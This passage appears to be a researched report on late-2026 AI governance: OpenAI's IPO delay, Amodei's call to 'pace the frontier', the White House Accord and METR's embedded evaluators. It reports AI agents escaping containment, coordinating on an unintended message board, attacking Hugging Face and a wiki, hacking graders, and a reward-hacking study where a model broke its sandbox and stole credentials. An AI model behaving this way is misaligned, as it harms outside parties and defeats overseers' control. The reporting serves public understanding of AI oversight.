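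It does not fully answer Anthropic's concern. A competitor that ignored the pause would keep improving, and better security at OpenAI would not stop other companies from making the same discoveries themselves. Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say what anyone at either company thought of the idea.

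In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing the flaws in how developers reward models will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, which makes it more important to be able to slow down and gain time at that stage.

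### What the committee has visibly done since

The SSC is not publicly known to have delayed or blocked a model since Christiano joined. In October, a week after OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they addressed a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two advisory bodies. They disputed the reasons for their dismissal and wrote that it had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts.

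They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and to protect open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. They also asked it to preserve the monitorability of its models, meaning people's ability to detect dangerous behaviour, for instance by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. All three requests concern how OpenAI develops and tests AI, not only what it releases, so they fall where the committee's authority is least clear to outsiders. The SSC is not known to have answered publicly.

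OpenAI announced several safety measures in November. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, under 9 November. A week later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced work by four outside organisations, and on 18 November *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains and monitors its models from training to deployment. OpenAI published all of these under its own name. The SSC may have demanded some of them, approved them or merely heard about them.

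Its silence is weak evidence that it did nothing. It had formally requested two delays before, and the public learned of them only because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit.

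## Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026 (12 September)

On 11 September, two days after OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment, Altman gave an interview to Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, which the magazine published the next day. He said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. But OpenAI had been leaning towards a 2027 listing since June, when its advisers were worried about the stock market and Altman was holding out for a higher price.

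### What Altman told Fortune

Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. When Shontell pressed him on whether he was ruling out 2026 in favour of 2027, he answered, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together, and that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

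Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 but did not commit to another year. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, wrote that the listing would not take place until 2027, while Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, wrote "2027 or later". Altman was vaguer, saying OpenAI would list when the business was ready, and when the company was ready in view of "what the moment is like in society with this technology". Outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI meets that condition. Still, as Estrada points out, nobody at OpenAI had previously confirmed on the record that it would not list in 2026.

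Altman linked the delay to the possibility of pausing. He said OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reach new levels of capability, to give safety work time to progress. He also hinted at a pact with other AI companies to slow down. Shontell asked what he would do if he realised AI could not be built safely. By her account, he said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development altogether.

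Investors could not easily have stopped Altman. They could refuse OpenAI more money, but *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) points out that only the foundation can replace the directors who employ him. The promise is untested, since OpenAI's only known pause in training, in August, lasted two weeks.

Altman also defended OpenAI's division into a nonprofit and a for-profit company. "We have put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time," he said, and the present situation was "kind of why". He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" to fulfil its mission.

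### What OpenAI had planned before September

Altman had given a similar reason for staying private in June 2023, when he said he might one day have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would disagree with (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*).

By late 2025, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was preparing an IPO for 2026 or 2027 at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Altman responded that there was no date and no board decision, but that he assumed an IPO would happen someday (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Reuters also reported, almost a year before Altman's interview, that chief financial officer Sarah Friar was aiming to file in late 2026 and list in 2027 (Fortune, 2025).

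In a podcast that December, Altman said he was "0%" excited about running a public company, but he explained why OpenAI would probably have to become one. Communicate quotes him as saying "We need lots of capital," and he added that OpenAI would at some point exceed the limits on how many shareholders a private company can have. US rules require a company with more than about 2,000 registered shareholders to publish regular accounts even if its shares are not listed.

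OpenAI moved faster than Friar's reported plan. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, saying it expected the news to leak. OpenAI wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that a listing might be a while off, because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". It did not say what these were or mention safety. The filing gave it the option of going public sooner. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* explains that regulators give feedback on a confidential draft, so the company can act quickly when it chooses to.

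OpenAI almost immediately became less likely to use that option in 2026. On 25 June the New York Times, citing three people involved in OpenAI's internal discussions, reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to the summary of that report in 凤凰网's *SpaceX IPO后股价动荡 OpenAI倾向于推迟至明年上市* (2026), OpenAI had hired banks and lawyers to prepare for a listing in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and Altman had pushed them to find a way to a $1 trillion valuation. They told him he could wait until 2027 for that price or accept a lower one and list sooner. He replied that lowering the target was out of the question.

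The advisers warned that small investors might not be eager for OpenAI's shares. They were worried mainly by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which had gone public that month in the largest IPO in history. It raised more than $85 billion, ended its first day worth $1.77 trillion and passed $2.5 trillion within a week, according to Fortune. Its shares then fell from a high of $202 to $153 by 25 June. On those figures SpaceX was probably still worth a little more than on its first day, but people who bought near the top had quickly lost about a quarter of their money. Technology shares in general were also falling, as investors doubted that AI companies could grow as fast as they promised.

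Bloomberg gave much the same explanation that day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). The news pushed down shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). All of this happened before the Hugging Face attack became public in July, so the shift towards 2027 cannot have been a response to public alarm over that attack or to Coxon's later resignation.

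On 19 August, three weeks before the Fortune interview, Friar told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027," if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). A 2026 listing depended on growth holding up, and Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) noted that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue while OpenAI's losses were widening.

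### Whether OpenAI could afford to wait

Delaying a listing does a company little harm if it can raise the money elsewhere. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a private funding round in which investors committed $122 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). This was more than the $85 billion SpaceX raised in the largest IPO ever. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money.

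Investors often pay large commitments in instalments, and OpenAI has not published accounts showing how much of the $122 billion committed in March it had received by September, or how fast it was spending the money. Its revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, and it hoped to triple that in 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *科技股拖累大盘，OpenAI或将IPO推迟至2027年*. The March commitments were more than nine times the 2025 revenue. Estrada reports that Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, that annualised revenue had grown 20 percent between June and July. OpenAI was losing money and spending heavily on data centres, so it would need more capital eventually, but nothing public suggests that it needed to sell shares in the last three months of 2026.

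In September OpenAI also proposed to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By late October it was negotiating at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American firm Coatue, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). People familiar with the deal told Dina it was an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO.

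The Financial Times reported on 30 October that OpenAI had also cut the amount it was seeking, to up to $20 billion. According to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), OpenAI had set investors a deadline that day, some of them had reduced their share of the round, and it had secured about $11 billion. AI stocks fell sharply the same day, after a week in which investors had questioned whether spending on data centres and chips would pay off. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, treated the $11 billion as money already raised, but the round was still open. On 2 December, Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had since extended the round.

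By December, waiting to list had therefore become less comfortable than it looked in September. The $11 billion was less than a tenth of what investors had promised in March. But the valuation was still almost 50% higher than in March, and above the $1 trillion Altman had insisted on in June. A listing in the same weeks would have faced the same doubts about AI spending.

OpenAI's stated plans have changed little since the interview. On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference in California that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes wrote on 1 December that the company now expected to list in the first half of that year. The report named no source and presented the date as a new delay from 2026, although OpenAI had given up on 2026 by September at the latest. If the report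 is right, OpenAI has narrowed its 2027 target rather than delayed it. OpenAI is not known to have published its S-1.

### Whether safety is a reason to stay private

Altman's remark about decisions that go against shareholders' interests suggests how staying private might help. A listing would bring disclosure duties, a visible share price and greater exposure to lawsuits, which might discourage OpenAI from pausing when it should.

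Disclosure is a fairly strong reason for delay, at least for the autumn of 2026. A company that sells shares has to describe its prospects accurately, and OpenAI did not know its own. Earlier in the week of the interview, Altman had told employees that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report that Ma cites. Anyone buying shares at a $1 trillion valuation would have been paying for growth that OpenAI might soon decide to hold back. OpenAI could have disclosed this risk, but buyers would have had little to help them price it.

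That is a reason to be fair to investors, but the wider public might have been better off with the prospectus. OpenAI apparently kept quiet for months about its agents' takeover of the German-language wiki. A listed company has to report events that matter to the value of its shares. That duty would not cover some safety failures, because an escape that costs the company nothing may not matter to investors. But as a private company, OpenAI decides how much to publish about most of its business.

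The share price is a more direct threat to caution. On the Monday after the interview, S&P 500 futures were down 0.78 percent. The newsletter *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026) linked the drop to investors' thoughts about an AI slowdown. One morning's drop is weak evidence, particularly because the war in Iran was pushing up oil prices, but a pause at a listed OpenAI would plausibly have hurt its shares.

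If the share price fell, the foundation's control of the board would protect OpenAI's directors from angry shareholders, but employees and the foundation would still lose money. Altman told Vanity Fair in October that the mission would come before the share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He holds no equity in OpenAI, so he would lose less than most of his colleagues.

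Private investors can also put pressure on a company, and during negotiations for a new funding round they may have more power over it than the stock market would. OpenAI was approaching private investors in the same month that Altman said it felt no pressure to list, and some of them later reduced the amount they were willing to invest. Announcing a long pause during those negotiations could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars.

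The risk of lawsuits is a weaker reason for OpenAI to stay private than for most companies. Its directors must set profit aside when they decide safety issues, so a shareholder who sued over profit lost to a pause would have a poor case. If the share price fell, shareholders could more plausibly sue by claiming that OpenAI had hidden how likely a pause was. But OpenAI could largely protect itself by warning buyers in advance, and that warning would be useful to everyone else as well.

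The best argument for waiting may be that a listing is hard to undo. OpenAI can go public later, but a company worth a trillion dollars can't realistically buy out its public shareholders and become private again. If OpenAI had enough money and its leaders thought the coming months might require drastic decisions, it made sense to wait.

This doesn't explain why 2027 should be any better. Christiano's September estimates imply that the annual risk will rise. Altman said that society would have to contend with the models at each new level of capability, and the models of 2027 will be more capable. Waiting a year helps if companies and governments use the time to agree on rules, so that OpenAI no longer has to choose between pausing and keeping up with its competitors. Altman named that cooperation as part of the work to be done, but he did not say that OpenAI would stay private until it succeeded.

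Altman's defence of OpenAI's complicated structure is also hard to reconcile with his case for staying private. The foundation could keep its right to appoint the directors after a listing. If that right already lets OpenAI act against its shareholders' interests, the company has less need to stay private to be free to pause. Otherwise, the foundation's control protects it less than he suggested.

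### How much safety had to do with the delay

*Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) was the most sceptical of the early reports. Stan observes that the listing date had been 2027 for months, while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness and then to safety. Stan thinks the safety explanation could still be true, but that anyone who reported the delay as a decision made that week had the sequence wrong. Stan mistakenly places Friar's all-hands meeting, which took place in August, before the June reports. The correct order supports Stan's main point, because it shows that OpenAI was still planning to list in 2027 shortly before Altman spoke.

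OpenAI was not on course to list in 2026 even before the summer's incidents and Coxon's posts, which suggests that safety did not decide the matter. Altman had refused to lower his price in June, and the market was still unsettled in September. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to avoid a direct comparison with Anthropic, which was ahead on revenue. Safety was a more flattering explanation than any of these, and OpenAI gave up almost nothing by offering it.

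Safety seems to have been more than an excuse, though. Altman had worried about how investors would react to strange decisions as early as 2023, when he had no listing to postpone. OpenAI had also interrupted its training in August, presumably at some loss to itself. The valuation obstacle of June had shrunk too. By September OpenAI expected private investors to value it at $1.4 trillion, far above Altman's minimum, and it had already submitted its draft S-1 to the regulator. Anthropic had filed only a week before OpenAI and went ahead that autumn. OpenAI might have tried to do the same, but Altman chose to rule it out.

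The most plausible account combines the two. Commercial reasons had made a listing in 2026 unlikely by the end of June, and the events of the summer gave OpenAI a further reason not to revive the plan. Coxon's resignation probably contributed very little to the delay itself. Altman described the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But the resignation may well have led to the announcement. Shontell wrote that she flew to San Francisco in a week when Coxon's warning had brought public concern to "a fever pitch". Her questions got Altman to say publicly what OpenAI had told only its staff and advisers.

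Better evidence may appear when OpenAI goes public, because the SEC makes companies publish their earlier confidential drafts along with the final S-1. If OpenAI stopped updating its draft at the end of June, the stock market explains nearly all of the decision not to list in 2026. If it was still preparing for an autumn sale in August and then stopped, safety probably mattered a good deal more. Its board minutes would settle the question more directly, but they are likely to become public only through a lawsuit.

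OpenAI's behaviour in 2027 will also help show whether it delayed its listing for safety or for a better share price. The weak market of October and November gave it a reason to wait regardless of its views on safety, so those months can't settle the question. If share prices recover and OpenAI lists at once, with no agreement between companies and no visible progress on controlling its models, it was probably waiting for a better price. If it passes up a good opportunity to list because that work is unfinished, Altman's explanation will look much stronger.

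## Anthropic promises access to outside evaluators and calls for a slowdown (12 September)

On 12 September, the day Fortune published its interview with Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the whole AI industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). He immediately committed Anthropic to one measure, giving outside evaluators access close to an employee's, but did not commit it to slowing down on its own.

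Amodei calls the slowdown "pacing". Companies would keep training models and doing research, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The definition does not specify how much time is enough.

### Why Amodei wanted a slowdown

Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him over the previous few months. One, he said, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that if unchecked, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI.

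In June, Anthropic had reported that it was producing eight times as much code per quarter, as the Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) recalled in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Code output is a poor measure of research progress, since a company can write a lot of code without discovering anything. But Amodei could also see Anthropic's unpublished results, and OpenAI was predicting that AI might do all AI research work within 18 months. The two rivals were describing the same trend, though both benefit when investors believe in it.

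His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated it and counted about 1,200 agents, according to Vonk. The agents had learned to communicate through a message board not intended for them, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Amodei thought the incident should be taken seriously even though nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere,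 including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

People proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei still thinks it made little sense then. Those models could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

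The essay links to an Anthropic study that shows the kind of work he had in mind. According to Vonk's summary, researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments (tasks with automatic graders) with known loopholes that let the model earn its reward without doing the task. By the end, 40 percent of the model's attempts involved some form of cheating. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. OpenAI's agents had done much the same in reality, so the study offers a plausible explanation of their behaviour that developers can test and perhaps correct.

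Amodei also hoped for progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He admitted that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of it, but estimated that a focused effort could greatly improve that understanding in one to two years.

He estimates that a dangerous swarm might be possible between March and September 2027, and that the safety work needs another year or two. If he is right, companies would have to slow down almost at once.

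### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

The first is for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors from an organisation such as METR with continuing access similar to that of employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the alignment of its models, including how it trains them. Anthropic adopted this step alone, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

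The second step, which depends on Anthropic's rivals, is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The limits are harder than the standards because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, which forbids them to restrict competition among themselves, even if their motives are good. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Vonk, that support would be an antitrust waiver.

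In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China. The agreements Vonk describes range from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Amodei considered the strongest version unlikely.

The steps did not include a slowdown by Anthropic alone, which the company had already rejected for much the same reason it gave when it dropped its pledge in February. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes doubted that the proposed measures would address the danger Amodei described. That doubt was justified on the day of the essay, since the only measure in force let outsiders observe. Any slowdown depended on Anthropic's competitors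 and the US government.

### Why he put evaluators first

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to limit how much AI research they hand over to AI, each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and each would know that the other would too. Unless they could check on each other, the more suspicious company would cheat first, and the agreement would fail even if both sincerely wanted it.

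Outsiders cannot check for a slowdown by looking at products, because the work that would have to slow down happens long before a release. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, Vonk notes, and METR was not allowed to query it even while investigating the attack.

Company reports do not solve the problem either. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades AI companies on their documentation, singled out that sentence as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

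Anthropic's explanations of its own incidents show why outside access matters. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. According to Calvin, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals, best explained why Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the statement back. In its essay, it attributed the incidents partly to its own imperfect filtering of broken training environments. An evaluator with access to those environments might have noticed the problem before Anthropic gave Congress the wrong impression.

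An evaluator with a desk and a badge can see when a training run starts, read internal incident reports and ask the staff about them. This reassures the public and rival companies only if the evaluator is free to tell them what it finds, and the terms of METR's access soon came into dispute. Evaluators at Anthropic also can't verify anything about OpenAI, so the first step supports a pact only when all its parties have taken it.

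Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The media scholar Dave Karpf criticized the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), arguing that banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties, and that METR has no such penalties behind it. He is right about the arrangement in September. Amodei wanted governments to make evaluators compulsory, which could provide such penalties, but until they do, an evaluator who finds a broken promise can only make it public or leave.

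### OpenAI promises the same

Altman replied on X within hours, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called giving independent evaluators employee-like access a great idea, promised that OpenAI would do the same and said it would have more to share soon.

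This fits what Altman had told his staff and Fortune earlier that week, when he talked about slowing OpenAI's most advanced work and hinted at a pact with other companies.

Other competitors agreed just as quickly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also approved. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

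The agreement was remarkable because these people rarely agree, but it committed them to very little. Each could sincerely favour a slowdown that included everyone and still continue at full speed until it began. OpenAI, however, could keep Altman's promise about evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

In October, the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed from its safety and alignment staff were still asking it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. That month, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. In mid-November, about nine weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI presented the first phase of its embedded assessments, with work by four outside organisations.

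By December, OpenAI had therefore begun to do what Altman promised, and with more organisations than the one Amodei had named as an example. The number of organisations matters less than the conditions of their access. Altman promised access like an employee's, which is much more than an invitation to test a particular model or safeguard. Assessors on a limited project may do excellent work, but they cannot tell a competitor whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace while they are away.

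OpenAI is not publicly known to have slowed its most advanced work again after its two-week pause in August. On 29 September it introduced a new personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. These launches suggest that any caution had not yet affected OpenAI's business, but they don't prove that Altman had changed his mind, because a company can release products while it slows research on the next model.

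### The White House Accord

Amodei's second step needed the government's help, and President Donald Trump refused it almost immediately. He first rejected pacing during a visit to Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage. According to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech observed that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had just endorsed.

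Trump wanted the industry to look after its own safety. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He wanted "super intelligence" to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as two pages long, with signatures taking up one page.

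Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in ways nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
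- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

The six companies also promised to hold regular meetings and work out common safety standards there.

The accord creates no legal requirements and has no penalty for a company that never hires an auditor. Members of the public could not sue over a broken promise. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu described the result as a formal version of industry self-regulation. According to Mascellino, the text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but it sets no date or condition.

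The companies that signed already had several of the practices on the list in place, as Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. OpenAI, for example, had long had its Safety and Security Committee. Deutscher added that existing safeguards do not always work, as the Hugging Face attack had shown.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If so, people at OpenAI noticed the danger, and the problem was how its leaders responded. The accord's fourth layer addresses this by making a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. But it relies on directors who are willing to overrule the executives, and it lets the companies choose those directors.

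Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The resemblance is partial, because an auditor who visits once a year and reports to the board could satisfy the accord's third layer but could not do what Amodei wanted from evaluators with continuing access.

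More importantly, none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The pact Altman had hinted at would have needed to set such a limit, but no such pact had appeared by early December. The regular meetings provide for common standards, half of Amodei's second step. The other half, agreeing on limits, still faces the same two obstacles as in September. The companies risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on limits by themselves, and the president, who could help them, thinks a slowdown would help China.

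The White House and China made a small start on Amodei's third step in September by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomed. The hotline helps the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In the essay, Amodei had asked governments to require more of frontier companies. The draft did so in some respects but would have weakened other checks on them. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, a bill already before Congress, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

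Calvin objected that some of the draft's wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems, and that it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That standard fits poorly with Amodei's essay. He wanted to slow down because of what AI might do in 6 to 12 months, and a judge could reasonably decide that such a risk was not imminent.

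Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it said was not precise enough. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better. On 30 November he took a clearer position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal rules should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both state law and liability.

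The second essay is much closer to the first than the leaked draft was, but it is only an outline. Anthropic's sincerity will be easier to judge by the wording it supports when Congress takes up a bill.

### The objection that Anthropic keeps building

Amodei publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had posted four days before the first essay. Both thought that the industry was heading towards AI that improves itself, that competition made the danger worse and that the companies had to slow down together. But Coxon suggested that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving what models can do, while Amodei ruled out a halt. Amodei said that the acceleration of AI and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him. Both came before the resignation, and he had also signed the July open letter. Coxon's posts could still have affected when Amodei published the essay or how much he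 promised in it.

When Amodei agreed with the warning, his company was winning the race he wanted to slow, as Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a $30 trillion market while it prepared to list. Karpf's objection did not depend on Amodei being insincere. He argued that an executive's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and that Amodei was very concerned but not enough to delay the listing. Delaying it would not in itself have slowed any research, but much of the money raised would pay for computing power, which makes faster progress possible.

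In October, Calvin made the charge more specific by listing what Anthropic had done in the past year. It had agreed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, started a team to design its own chips, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, where Claude now led 26 percent of development tasks. Calvin also cited the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February and the company's comment after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

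Amodei replied that the chips, the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and that the changes to Anthropic's safety policy were necessary for flexibility. He accepted responsibility for some mistakes, including the remark about second place. He answered Calvin's list with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money: supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, delaying its model Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and putting strict biological safeguards on its models.

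These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, although Mowshowitz thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down. Everything Amodei described as ordinary business in his reply makes the next model arrive sooner. Those plans predate the essay, which explains why Anthropic made them but not why it should continue them unchanged after its chief executive has concluded that the industry is moving too fast.

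He gave a fuller answer in the second essay. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so he thinks that the risk depends mostly on how they build it and that Anthropic can change this by example. When it adopts a safety practice that attracts good employees or customers, competitors copy the practice to keep up. Amodei calls this the race to the top and says it works best for the company in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks a pause or a stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

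Altman quickly copied the promise about evaluators, which is a good example of the race to the top. But copying works for measures that put a competitor at little disadvantage, and slowing down would put it at a large one. Amodei's promise to stop is also weaker than the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. The new promise applies only if Anthropic changes its mind about whether safe AI is possible, and Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

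Mowshowitz also argued that Anthropic's example pushes its rivals towards safer practices, but its success pushes them towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade if even the best practices are far from adequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still influence its rivals when it is behind them, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and still pursue its strategy.

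Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomed the second essay as a step in the right direction. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), his main disagreement with Amodei is over how long safety will take. Amodei hoped that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown within the United States could not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research and development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

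## The terms of METR's access and the dispute over its independence (September and October)

Anthropic took about a month to turn Amodei's promise of outside evaluators into a working arrangement. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six people from METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as an example, access close to an employee's. By then the blogger SE Gyges had argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to check it.

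### What METR is and who funds it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started as ARC Evals, a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. At first it mostly measured what agents could do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. It now also studies whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether their developers could detect and contain them.

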